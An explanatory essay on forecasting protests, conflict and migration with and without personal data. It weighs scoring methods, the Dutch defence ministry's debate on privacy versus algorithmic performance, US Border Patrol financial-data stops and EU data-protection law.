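# Forecasting unrest and social behaviour without personal data

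## What is forecast, from which data, and how forecasts are scored

Unrest and conflict forecasting estimates how large numbers of people will behave, such as whether a city will see a protest next week, how many people a war will kill next month, or how many migrants will arrive at a border. Most of the tools are statistical models that learn from past cases. Governments, armed forces and aid organisations want these forecasts so that they can move staff, supplies or troops in time. In October 2020, the Netherlands Ministry of Defence announced that it wanted armed forces capable of information-driven operations by 2035. *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres, 2023) collects Dutch military research on that plan, including one chapter on forecasting and another on the trade-off between privacy and algorithmic performance.

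The trade-off arises because many forecasting systems use data about identifiable people, such as their social media posts or the movements of their phones. Can a state anticipate social behaviour without processing such data, and how much accuracy would it lose? Some practitioners say good forecasts need data about individuals, while their opponents say the law and people's rights forbid collecting it. Others think records of events, places and totals are good enough, and some critics consider forecasting social behaviour unsound or harmful whatever data it uses. How far these groups disagree depends on what the state wants to forecast, which data it uses, and how the forecasts are scored.

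### From Project Camelot to ICEWS

The US Army tried to build a forecasting model of this kind in the 1960s. It planned Project Camelot through a research office at American University in Washington, aiming to predict when and how societies undergo violent change and to use that knowledge in an early warning system for revolutions. The historian Joy Rohde's *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (2007) describes a budget of four to six million dollars and a design in stages. Researchers would list relevant social variables from existing theory, weigh them against twenty-one case studies of internal wars since 1940, study five contemporary countries in depth, and then test the model on a single country. In the spring of 1965 the anthropologist Hugo Nutini told scholars in Chile that the National Science Foundation was paying for the project. The sociologist Johan Galtung, who had a copy of the task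 statement, revealed that the sponsor was the Army, and a committee of Chilean deputies announced an investigation. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot on 8 July 1965, before the research had begun. Camelot was meant to study whole societies, and the outcry concerned military sponsorship and Chilean sovereignty rather than the privacy of individuals.

Later programmes replaced the case studies with computers and news reports. From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, US political scientists and computer specialists designed a Crisis Early Warning and Monitoring System meant to forecast conflict better than human analysts, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Joy Rohde publishes article in Isis on "Pax Technologica"* (2018). Schrodt (2023), a political scientist who built much of the later software, recalls that students, contractors and naval cadets coded one early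 dataset by hand from the *New York Times*. In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consultancy, put its funding at $40 million up to 2011. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, built models for ICEWS that forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence and domestic and international crises in 29 countries, month by month and three months ahead. *Wired* magazine criticised ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, although the project covered only Asia at the time, as Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) pointed out. By about 2015 it covered 177 countries and drew on some 6,000 news sources, but its models used no social media, according to *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications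 association. Updates to the ICEWS data ended in April 2023, and the POLECAT dataset has succeeded it.

### Events, quantities and persons

Some forecasts concern an event in a place. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) used news headlines and the official record of past roadblocks to estimate the chance that social conflict would block Bolivia's main highways on a given day, one to seven days ahead. The forecast does not mention any individual, but a few people can decide whether such an event happens. If a union's executive committee votes one evening to block a road, the decision will not show up in income statistics, though it may well show up in the members' messages. It is therefore unclear whether data about places are enough to forecast such events.

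Other forecasts estimate a quantity, such as deaths, arrivals, or the number of protests in a province. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (Von der Maase, 2025) divides Africa and the Middle East into squares about 55 kilometres wide and uses only past deaths to estimate the probability and scale of deadly violence in each, up to 36 months ahead. Individual differences tend to average out in such totals, so an agency that needs to know whether 2,000 or 20,000 people will cross a border next month gains little from knowing who they are. The averaging fails when everyone reacts to the same shock, such as a closed crossing or a rumour, but a forecaster can usually record the shock by place and date, without personal data.

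A forecast of what a named person will do, such as join a riot, is information about an identifiable person, so it is personal data whatever inputs are used. This holds even for a general model, because someone has to apply it to that person to make the forecast.

Forecasting events can overlap with forecasting what particular people will do. *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) describes Glean, a model that forecasts political events in cities and can also infer who is likely to take part. The actors in such data are often broad categories such as "Citizen" or "Police", but where the records identify individuals, the same method could return a person's name.

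### Kinds of input

Structural data are the furthest removed from individuals. One example is a country's child mortality rate, which forecasters use as a rough measure of poverty. Such data give some indication of where conflict is likely but very little of when, because they change slowly and statistical offices often publish them once a year. For this reason, von der Maase considers them unsuitable for predicting short-term developments.

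Event data change faster. A typical record in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's collection gives the date and place of a clash and the number of people it killed. Researchers code some collections by hand, and software codes others directly from news text. The software makes mistakes, which carry over into forecasts made from the data. Ward and colleagues reported that the ICEWS coder's precision had improved from 50 percent to over 70, compared with a peak of around 80 for human coders.

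Aggregate data on behaviour come next, such as the popularity of a search term in a region, which Google publishes as Google Trends. News text is also a large source, and the Bolivian archive alone holds 916,110 headlines. Person-level data are at the far end, with one record per individual, account or device. They include posts with account names attached and phone location records in which a code replaces each subscriber's name. EMBERS, a US system that forecast protests in Latin America, used tweets among other sources. The phone records are pseudonymised but not anonymous, since whoever holds the key can reverse the code.

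Open-source information spans this whole range, and its name misleads people because public information can still be personal. Whether data-protection law applies depends on whom the information is about, regardless of who can see it. A tweet that anyone can read is personal data if it relates to an identifiable author, and so is a newspaper report that a named activist called a strike. Event datasets have the same problem because they are built from news. In *POLECAT Documentation*, Scarborough defines event data as coded interactions between actors, and lists individuals among the actors, along with groups and states. A system can therefore avoid social media entirely, as ICEWS did, and still hold records about named people.

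Aggregates also raise a problem, because someone has to process individual records to produce them. Deng and Ning give the number of tweets expressing anger in a city as an example of an input. The model receives one number per day, but somebody has to collect the tweets and classify each one. Similarly, a researcher who downloads a Google Trends series never sees an individual search, but Google does. Anyone assessing an "aggregate" forecast should ask who compiled the totals and what happened to the individual records afterwards.

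### How a forecast is set up

Most systems share one design, which Deng and Ning write out formally. Each location has slowly changing features *S*, such as population, and faster-changing features *X*, such as last week's count of protests. The model receives *S* and the recent history of *X*, and learns a function *f*(*S*, *X*) → *Y*, where *Y* is what happens later. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast period begins, and the window is how long that period lasts. For example, with 90 days of history, a horizon of seven days and a window of three, *Y* is whether a protest occurs between the seventh and the tenth day from now. The model outputs a probability when *Y* is a yes or no. When *Y* is a number, it outputs an expected count or, better, a range of counts with a probability for each.

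The Bolivian forecast covers the entire country because more than 90 percent of headlines do not specify a highway. A haulage firm therefore cannot use it to get a forecast for a particular road.

A fair test uses only information available when the forecast was made. A model trained on the same outcomes it is tested on can fit them almost perfectly and still be useless for forecasting new ones. For each of 1,762 days, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti retrained their models on information up to the day before, then forecast the following week.

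### How forecasts are scored

A forecast probability becomes a warning when it exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 30 percent. Suppose analysts follow 100 districts for 100 weeks, and unrest breaks out in 100 of these 10,000 district-weeks, a base rate of 1 percent. Their model gives warning of 80 percent of the outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the district-weeks without one.

| | Unrest | No unrest | Total |
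|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of outbreaks that a warning preceded, is 80 out of 100. Precision, the share of warnings that an outbreak followed, is 80 out of 575, or about 14 percent. Precision is low even though only 5 percent of quiet weeks trigger a warning, because there are 99 quiet weeks for every violent one. To raise precision to 50 percent with the same recall, the analysts would have to cut false alarms to 0.8 percent of quiet weeks. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is not a useful measure here, because a model that never issued a warning would score 99 percent, while this model scores about 95 percent.

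Precision depends largely on the base rate. Social conflict blocked Bolivian highways on roughly 40 percent of days, and at that rate a model with the same 80 percent recall and 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 91 percent. If the model were applied to ten million adults, of whom 100 will commit an act of political violence this year, it would flag 80 of the 100 and almost 500,000 of the rest, so about one flag in 6,250 would be correct. Better data might lower the false-alarm rate, but it would have to fall very far for most flags to be correct.

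Lowering the probability threshold at which a model forecasts conflict catches more conflicts but raises more false alarms. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) used a well-known model of civil war, built on structural data up to 1999, to forecast the years 2000 to 2009, in which 40 new civil conflicts began across 1,310 country-years. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model caught two of the 40 and raised no false alarms. At 10 percent it caught 15 and raised 245 false alarms, and at 5 percent it caught 24 and raised 495. Which threshold is best depends on how harmful a missed war is compared with a needless deployment, which cannot be determined statistically.

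The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with unrest higher than a randomly chosen case without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best Bolivian model reached a modest 0.677 one day ahead, while the ICEWS models of Ward and colleagues reached between 0.92 and 0.98 on data held back from training. However, the AUC does not account for the base rate. The district-week model, with its single threshold, has an AUC of 0.875, but six out of seven of its warnings are wrong.

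The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all cases, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

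Brier scores for rare events look better than they are. Forecasting the base rate *b* every time scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.0099 for the district-weeks. The civil war model scored 0.03 in the test above, which seems excellent, but repeating the base rate of 3 percent would have scored the same. A score therefore means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that the model has to beat. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti report that adding news content to a purely seasonal model improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.220, or by 10.9 percent. Repeating Bolivia's base rate every day would have scored about 0.24, slightly better than the seasonal model, and against that baseline the gain is real but smaller, between 7 and 9 percent.

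Forecasts of counts need other measures. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which forecasts deaths in conflict, mainly uses the continuous ranked probability score. This score measures how far the whole range of forecast values lies from the number that occurred. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error. One of the paper's baselines uses the deaths observed from November 2016 to October 2017 as the range of possibilities for every month of 2018. Such baselines are hard to beat because most places at war one year are still at war the next.

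Because of that persistence, a model can also score well overall while missing new conflicts. Ward and colleagues' newer model, presented in 2013, combined structural data with events coded from the news. It had an AUC of 0.98 and a precision of 86 percent on months outside its training data. Those months contained 286 cases of a country in conflict, but the article lists only four new conflicts among them. For the month in which the fighting began, the model gave Senegal a probability of 26 percent and Nigeria 11 percent. For Libya and Syria in 2011, it gave less than 0.1 percent.

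## The case that good forecasts need data about individuals

The newer model by Ward and colleagues, which used structural data and news reports, did not forecast the fighting in Libya and Syria. People who think good forecasts need data about individuals would expect such failures. They argue that people make plans, form loyalties and make contacts before an outbreak, and that signs of this appear in messages, movements and payments earlier than in newspapers.

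Job Timmermans and Roy Lindelauf of the Netherlands Defence Academy give a careful version of this argument in their chapter of the book by Pijpers and colleagues. They discuss bulk datasets, such as communications records and lists of airline passengers' names, which cover large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to intelligence services. Analysts need the whole dataset because they seldom know in advance which few people will matter, and because they need the ordinary records to recognise an unusual one.

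Timmermans and Lindelauf treat performance as a moral as well as a technical matter. An armed force that detects threats early can act to prevent them, and more precise targeting can reduce civilian deaths. A ministry that declines to use a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it but may make other people less safe.

### The diagram

To show this conflict, the two researchers adapt a diagram that the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues devised for engineers who cannot fully satisfy two values at once. The horizontal axis is algorithmic performance, such as the ability to find potential targets in a large dataset, and the vertical axis is privacy. A design at the top right would achieve both in full. At the bottom right, the ministry disregards privacy entirely to get the best performance, and at the top left it keeps privacy intact by not using the technology. Timmermans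 and Lindelauf consider neither extreme acceptable.

Technical solutions lie between these corners. The method of k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others, appears as a single point. Differential privacy appears as a curve because its user can adjust the strength of the protection. The curve slopes downwards from left to right, so privacy falls as performance rises.

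A horizontal line across the diagram can then represent the minimum level of privacy. The law sets a hard limit, and public opinion or an organisation's own culture may demand more. A solution below the line is ruled out however well it performs. They suggest that the Dutch defence ministry's line is higher than that of Dutch society in general because the ministry has a monopoly on the use of force and works under close public scrutiny. The lines for China and Russia are much lower. When national security is under threat, the ministry's own line may drop, allowing it to move down the curve to less privacy and better performance.

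The plot is conceptual and contains no measurements. Timmermans and Lindelauf say that the exact shape of the curve is unknown, that they estimated only the relative positions of the thresholds, and that a value such as privacy may not fit on a numerical scale. These caveats weaken their later use of the area between the ministry's line and its adversaries' lines to represent the performance the ministry forgoes, because an area has no meaning without units on both axes. That loss would instead be the horizontal distance between the points where the curve crosses the ministry's line and an adversary's line, which depends on the curve's steepness. If the curve is almost vertical there, the ministry could give up a great deal of privacy and gain very little performance.

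### Can removing data improve a forecast?

Timmermans and Lindelauf write that an increase in privacy "will never yield better algorithmic performance", and conclude that ethical restrictions on algorithms "do not come for free". They offer no proof, but a standard result in information theory supports the first statement.

Let *Y* be the outcome, such as whether a protest happens, and let *X* be the full records about individuals. Let *Z* be anything computed from *X* alone, such as the totals, or the same records with some columns deleted. The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*X*) measures how much, on average, knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. There are two ways to add up what *X* and *Z* together reveal about *Y*, and they must give the same answer:

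*I*(*Y*;*X*) + *I*(*Y*;*Z*|*X*) = *I*(*Y*;*Z*) + *I*(*Y*;*X*|*Z*)

The vertical bar means "when the following is already known". Someone who knows *X* learns nothing more from *Z*, so the second term on the left is zero, which leaves:

*I*(*Y*;*Z*) = *I*(*Y*;*X*) − *I*(*Y*;*X*|*Z*)

The last term cannot be negative, so *I*(*Y*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*;*X*). Anyone who has the individual records can compute the totals, and so can make every forecast that someone with only the totals could make. Removing data therefore cannot improve the best possible forecast. Adding random noise to the records does not improve it either, because the noise carries no information about the outcome.

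However, the inequality does not imply that restricting the data always makes forecasts worse. The loss is *I*(*Y*;*X*|*Z*), the information that individual records add about the outcome once the totals are known, and the inequality does not determine its size.

Suppose a union committee of three is deciding whether to block a road, and each member is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the others. Individual records show who is in favour, while the total shows only how many are. If the committee decides by majority, the total is enough to predict the decision. If the chair alone decides, a forecaster who knows the chair's opinion has a perfect Brier score of 0, one who knows only the total can expect 0.167, and one who knows neither can expect 0.25. The total therefore provides a third of the possible improvement. It would provide none if the committee consisted of the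 chair and one rival who always took the opposite side, because the number in favour would always be one.

A forecast loses nothing by using totals instead of individual records when the outcome depends only on those totals, as border arrivals roughly do. The case for individual data is strongest where a few people decide the outcome and the forecaster can find out who they are.

A model trained on few cases can even do better with fewer inputs. The inequality describes an ideal forecaster who already knows exactly how *X* relates to *Y*, but real forecasters have to estimate that relationship from past cases, and every extra input adds to what they must estimate. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to *n* past cases, with no constant term and *k* independent inputs, each normally distributed around zero. The regression's expected squared error on a new case is *v*(*n* − 1)/(*n* −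 *k* − 1), where *v* is the variation that the inputs cannot explain.

Suppose a model using five totals has a *v* of 1.2, and adding 30 measures drawn from individual records lowers it to 1, so the extra measures contain useful information. With 60 past cases, the model with all 35 inputs still has a higher expected error, 2.46 compared with 1.31 for the five totals. It has the lower expected error only with more than 186 cases. With 1,000, its expected error is 1.04, compared with 1.21 for the five totals.

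Unrest forecasters often have few cases to work with. In the civil war test by Ward and colleagues, only 40 new conflicts began worldwide in ten years. Millions of phone records from one country in one month do not solve this problem, because they describe only one case of a country that did or did not fall into conflict. An agency with the full records could also fit the smaller model, so it could still forecast at least as well as one without them, but it would have to know which inputs to leave out.

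The inequality also applies only when *Z* is computed from *X*. An agency that may not use personal data will often use different sources, such as food prices or newspaper reports, and the inequality cannot rank those against private messages. It also does not account for people changing their behaviour when they learn they are being watched. If organisers leave a platform because the police monitor it, the remaining records may be less useful than those the police would have had without monitoring. Only measured comparisons can show how much individual data help in practice.

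### The argument from rival states

Timmermans and Lindelauf also argue that a state with a lower privacy threshold may gain a military advantage over one with a higher threshold, because they expect better algorithms to mean more military power. Relying largely on studies by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, they report that China's army is developing bulk data analysis for command, surveillance and cybersecurity, and that Russia is working hard to catch up. China has introduced strict privacy rules, but these restrict companies, not the army. The same legislation has given the government more access to data held by Chinese firms, including data overseas. They find less evidence of restraint in Russia.

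This argument is serious, because a defence ministry's mistakes can cost lives and an opponent will not go easy on it because of its principles. But the evidence concerns what China and Russia are investing in and how little their armed forces worry about privacy. Timmermans and Lindelauf cite no case in which either country made a more accurate forecast than a Western state because it used more personal data. They say only that lower thresholds allow rivals' algorithms "to potentially perform better".

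Whether they do depends first on the steepness of the curve, which nobody has measured, and also on whom the data describe. Records about Chinese citizens may help Beijing anticipate unrest in China, but they give it no obvious advantage over the Dutch army. Data that Chinese firms hold about foreigners would be more relevant. Similarly, if the Netherlands responded by collecting more data about Dutch residents, that would do little to help the ministry forecast what Russian forces will do.

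The two researchers ask how much performance Western countries are willing to lose and can safely lose, and in what circumstances. They do not recommend matching China or Russia. They want lawyers, engineers and foreign policy experts to work with soldiers, civil society groups and the general public to answer the question.

### SPINN and the nuclear black market

Several of the applications that Timmermans and Lindelauf list do not obviously need personal data. One predicts where insurgents hide explosives, using past attacks and cultural variables, and another predicts border incursions. Their main example of a system that does use data about individuals concerns the illegal trade in nuclear material, which involves people, companies, research institutes and government bodies.

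Earlier studies of this trade examined networks of a few hundred members by hand. *SPINN* (Andrews, Kumar and Spezzano, 2015) automated the work. It started with lists of sanctioned entities and collected connections between individuals, companies and government organisations from sources such as LinkedIn and Bloomberg's company data. The resulting network had more than 74,000 nodes and 1.09 million links. Some nodes were already on a blacklist or a whitelist, and the researchers used these to train a classifier that labels the others as suspicious or unsuspicious.

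They tested it by cross-validation, dividing the labelled nodes into ten parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other nine. The best classifier had a Matthews correlation coefficient of just over 0.9. This coefficient takes hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections into account, and is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Of the ten most informative features, the top eight described a node's position in the network rather than the node itself. Timmermans and Lindelauf report that the system also picked out entities that nobody had previously identified as suspicious, including a British company specialising in mining zinc and other base metals.

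This finding about network position is the best evidence in the chapter for collecting data on people who are not suspects. Measuring a smuggler's position in a network requires data on the people they are linked to, most of whom are presumably innocent. Totals, such as the number of links per country, would lose this information because they do not show who is connected to whom.

The score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. A classifier that catches 95 percent of suspicious nodes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would score 0.9 on a test set with equal numbers of each. If only 1 percent of the 74,000 nodes were involved in smuggling, about five in six of its flags would be wrong. The list could still help an investigator who would otherwise start with 74,000 names, but it would be a poor basis for freezing someone's bank account.

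The researchers built the network outwards from entities that governments had already sanctioned, so a node's position may partly reflect how close it was to the start of the search, and the classifier may have learned from that. *SPINN* sorts nodes by their resemblance to known offenders. It does not forecast that a particular shipment will take place by a particular date, so it has no time horizon of the kind used in forecasts of unrest.

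Investigators can also look for suspicious companies without starting from people's LinkedIn profiles. C4ADS and NTI's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes a two-year pilot project in which two US non-profit organisations applied machine learning to publicly available trade data. NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds* reports that analysts searched millions of commercial trade transactions and found previously unknown companies that posed a proliferation risk. Trade data can include personal data, such as the names of directors or sole traders, but the unit of analysis is a company or a shipment. This project and *SPINN* used different data for different searches, so their results do not show which approach works better. They do suggest that the value of *SPINN* may lie in the network rather than in having people as some of its nodes.

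### Financial records and traffic stops

In the United States, border officials already use predictions about individuals to decide whom the police should stop. In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media on 8 September that the Border Patrol runs Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. These teams analyse people's financial activity and other data, then give local police the names of drivers who seem worth searching but are not suspected of any specific crime. Cox identified one team in the Spokane sector, near the Canadian border, and another in the Laredo sector, near the Mexican border.

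Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* centres on a man whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped one night in May 2026. The officer told him that his licence plate was partly obstructed. The police found cannabis products in the car, and the driver said he was taking them home from a licensed farm in California where he worked. They charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute. During the court case, he received a document in which a Border Patrol agent said he had prompted the stop. The agent had found financial activity "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and had also reviewed the man's criminal history.

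Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, defended the practice in general terms. A spokesperson quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* said the Border Patrol uses "intelligence-informed analysis and planning" to allocate resources and help identify threats, and that it follows the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements. The spokesperson would not discuss data sources, methods or targeting criteria, saying that disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public. According to Gizmodo, CBP also declined to say whether it obtains warrants for the financial information, or whether any of its other 18 sectors have such teams. A month later the agency had still not explained how it got the records, according to *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an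 analysis by the US privacy group EPIC.

The financial analysis belongs to a larger programme. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that Border Patrol was using licence-plate readers to find drivers whose journeys looked suspicious. The investigation, republished as PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns*, drew on interviews with eight former officials who knew the programme directly. In *Letter to CBP on LPRs* (2025), Senator Markey's office objected that the police were stopping and searching drivers, and arresting some of them, without any apparent cause. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* revealed from an internal document that CBP has also bought location data that came from online advertising, which let it follow phones over time.

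Choosing which car to stop requires data about individuals. A count of drug seizures per county might help the police decide which road to patrol, but not which driver to stop there. The teams' selection of drivers may still be inaccurate. Calculating its precision requires knowing how many drivers the teams referred to the police and how many of those were carrying anything illegal, and CBP has published neither figure with its reply.

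The Montana case cannot fill this gap, because failed stops are much less likely to become public than successful ones. The driver learned about the Border Patrol's role only because prosecutors charged him and had to hand over documents. If the police had searched him and let him go, he would have received no such papers and would probably still believe that the stop was about a licence plate. Even this success is hard to interpret, since the agent had looked at the man's criminal history as well as his finances. To find out what the financial records contributed, CBP would have to compare the results of stops that agents selected with those records and stops that they selected without them.

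## The data-protection case against using such data

The Border Patrol has not explained how it obtained the Montana driver's financial records. A European data-protection lawyer would ask about that before asking how many of its stops succeed. When a state collects data on many people it doesn't suspect of anything to guess what a few of them may do, it interferes with the rights of all of them. It may do this only if a law permits it, it has defined the purpose, and it can prove that the collection is necessary.

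Suppose a police force reads the public posts of 300,000 people to forecast a march that 3,000 will join. Ninety-nine percent of them will not march, and the rest will be marching lawfully. On the data-protection view, the interference begins when the police collect the posts, even if they never arrest anyone. Privacy International's *PI response to inquiry of UK JCHR on human rights and AI* (2025), a campaign group's evidence to a parliamentary committee, lists freedom of expression and peaceful assembly among the rights at stake. People who know that the police read posts about protests may stop writing them, or stay away from the protests.

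In 2019, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on records that British police had kept on John Catt, a peace campaigner in his eighties with no criminal record. The police kept them because he attended demonstrations at an arms factory where other people had broken the law. The court accepted that the police had reason to collect the information, but ruled that keeping it violated his right to private life, partly because the records revealed his political opinions.

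The objection applies even to accurate forecasts. Police would need a justification for searching every house in a street even if they always found the thief. Accuracy still matters to the test of necessity, because a tool that does not work cannot be necessary.

### Whether a public post is personal data

Most of the rules come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) of 2016, which has applied since 2018. To see how they work, consider a city's crisis office that wants to forecast protests so it can plan traffic diversions and ambulance shifts. Its tool would collect every public post that mentions the city, score each one for signs that people are planning a protest, and give the probability of a protest in each district over the coming week.

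The first legal question is whether the posts are personal data. Zwanenburg, in *Protection of personal data in military operations, including peace operations*, quotes the definition in Article 4: "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition makes no exception for information that the person has published. It mentions online identifiers, which include account names, and even an invented name often leads to a real person through photographs, friends or old posts. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, deciding whether a person is identifiable involves considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

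EU judges have read this test broadly. Lynskey's *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (2019) discusses the case of Patrick Breyer, who objected when German federal websites stored his internet address. Only his internet provider could connect the address to his name. The Court of Justice of the EU still held that the address was personal data, because after a cyber-attack the government could have obtained the name through the competent authorities. In another case, the court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, a post saying that Maria will bring the megaphone is personal data about both Maria and its author, even if Maria has never used social media.

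### Codes, totals, places and news

The crisis office might try to avoid the regulation by having a contractor replace the account names with codes. The Court of Justice of the EU considered such coded data in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It sent some of the comments in coded form to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several shareholders and creditors complained that the Board had not told them it would do this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle data, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside that judgment and sent the case back.

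The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author, so nobody has to examine its content, purpose or effect to establish the link. It also held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding really prevents that recipient from identifying the people concerned. The Board still had to tell the authors who would receive their data, because it knew who they were when it collected their comments.

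Burton calls the ruling ground-breaking in *Rethinking Personal Data*, but the title of Chiara (2025), *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, presents it as confirming an existing approach. The Breyer case supports Chiara, because the Court had already considered in that case what a particular website operator could find out.

Whether the crisis office holds personal data depends on what the contractor hands over. If the file contains the text of the posts, anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the account, so codes do very little to hide who wrote it. If the file contains only a code, a date, a district and a score, the office may be unable to identify anyone, and the file may not be personal data in its hands. The same file might be personal data in the hands of the police. If they have a legal power to demand the key from the contractor,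 then on the reasoning in Breyer they probably have a means of identifying who wrote the posts. Coding is therefore less likely to take data outside data-protection law when the agency holding it has strong investigative powers.

A daily total of angry posts per district is anonymous if enough people contribute to it, but a total of one in a small village may not be. Researchers have re-identified people in datasets that contained no names. Even when the total is anonymous, the GDPR applies to compiling it.

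Records of places are harder to classify. Lynskey considers PredPol, a program that predicts crime locations from only the type, place and time of past crimes. She argues that these inputs could be personal data, because police use them to decide how to treat the people in an area, and could combine them with camera footage or phone records to identify who was there. However, she also cites the Court's earlier ruling that the legal analysis in an immigration file did not relate to the applicant, and concludes that the position is uncertain. Her argument is strongest for precise locations. A burglary record with a house number reveals something about the people who live there, whereas a count of deaths in a square 55 kilometres wide reveals almost nothing about any one resident.

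Names in news reports are personal data. Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism, so a newspaper may be free to print them. An agency that copies a name into an event dataset is not doing journalism, so it needs its own justification.

### Which law applies

Whether the GDPR applies depends on who runs the tool and why, even if the software and the posts are identical.

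| Who runs the tool | Purpose | Main data-protection rules in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| City crisis office | Planning traffic and ambulances | GDPR |
| Police | Preventing violence at a march | Law Enforcement Directive |
| Intelligence service | Protecting national security | National law |
| Armed forces | Military operations | National law, which may extend the GDPR to them |

The boundaries between these rows are disputed. Lynskey notes that the Law Enforcement Directive covers policing at demonstrations and riots, even before officers know whether anyone has committed a crime. A government might instead argue that a large protest is a matter of national security, and she gives France's *gilets jaunes* as a possible example. If the argument succeeded, neither the directive nor the GDPR would apply. The GDPR still applies to private companies that work on law enforcement, unless national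 law has given them public powers for that purpose.

### From lawful basis to automated decisions

The crisis office falls under the GDPR, so it needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Consent is impractical, because the office cannot ask every author, and publishing a post is not consent to its analysis. Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" when performing their tasks, as companies often do. The office would therefore have to rely on a public-interest task laid down in EU or national law. A general duty to keep order is unlikely to justify collecting every post about a city, because people must be able to foresee from the law how the state will use their data. The EDPS stopped the EU asylum agency's social media monitoring in 2019 because it lacked a legal basis.

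Article 5 requires the office to specify its purpose before it collects anything. "Forecasting protests by district to plan ambulance shifts" would probably be specific enough, but "situational awareness" is too vague. Having collected data to plan ambulance shifts, the office could not pass the names of the angriest authors to the police without a separate legal ground. However, the regulation lets organisations reuse data for statistical purposes if they apply safeguards. Under Recital 162, they must not use the results to support decisions about particular people.

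The duty to fix a purpose in advance conflicts with Timmermans and Lindelauf's case for bulk data, which rests on the premise that analysts don't know beforehand who will matter. To a data-protection lawyer, this sounds like an admission that the agency cannot say what it needs. It also fairly describes how analysts discover unknown threats, so the GDPR requires a purpose to be fixed in advance even though a strict rule will sometimes prevent a discovery.

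The office must also ask whether it could manage with less data. Article 5 of the GDPR limits it to what is necessary for the purpose, so it has to consider alternatives such as notices that organisers file with the city, union calendars and local news. Suppose a forecast built on those sources has a Brier score of 0.18, and adding the posts lowers it to 0.17. The office would have to argue that an improvement of 0.01 justifies collecting the posts of hundreds of thousands of people. The GDPR doesn't specify how large the improvement must be, but an office that has never measured it has little basis for claiming that the posts are necessary. If the office does need the posts, it must still delete account names that don't help the forecast and keep the posts no longer than it has to.

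Posts about protests often reveal political opinions, trade union membership or religion. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by recording only which pages a person follows. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It may apply to an organiser's open call to march, but not to what the organiser wrote about someone else.

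The exception is also narrow. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and in 2024 the Court ruled that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about it for advertising. Likewise, an author who calls for one march does not thereby allow the city to compile a history of their politics. The office could instead rely on the exception for substantial public interest, but that also requires a specific law with safeguards.

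Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A forecast for a district is not a decision about any author, so this article would rarely affect the crisis office. It would matter if the tool flagged accounts and the city automatically banned their owners from the centre. Lynskey warned in 2019 that authorities could easily sidestep the ban on automated decisions. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A contractor that scores people for a client could also be making such decisions, even if an employee of the client signs each one.

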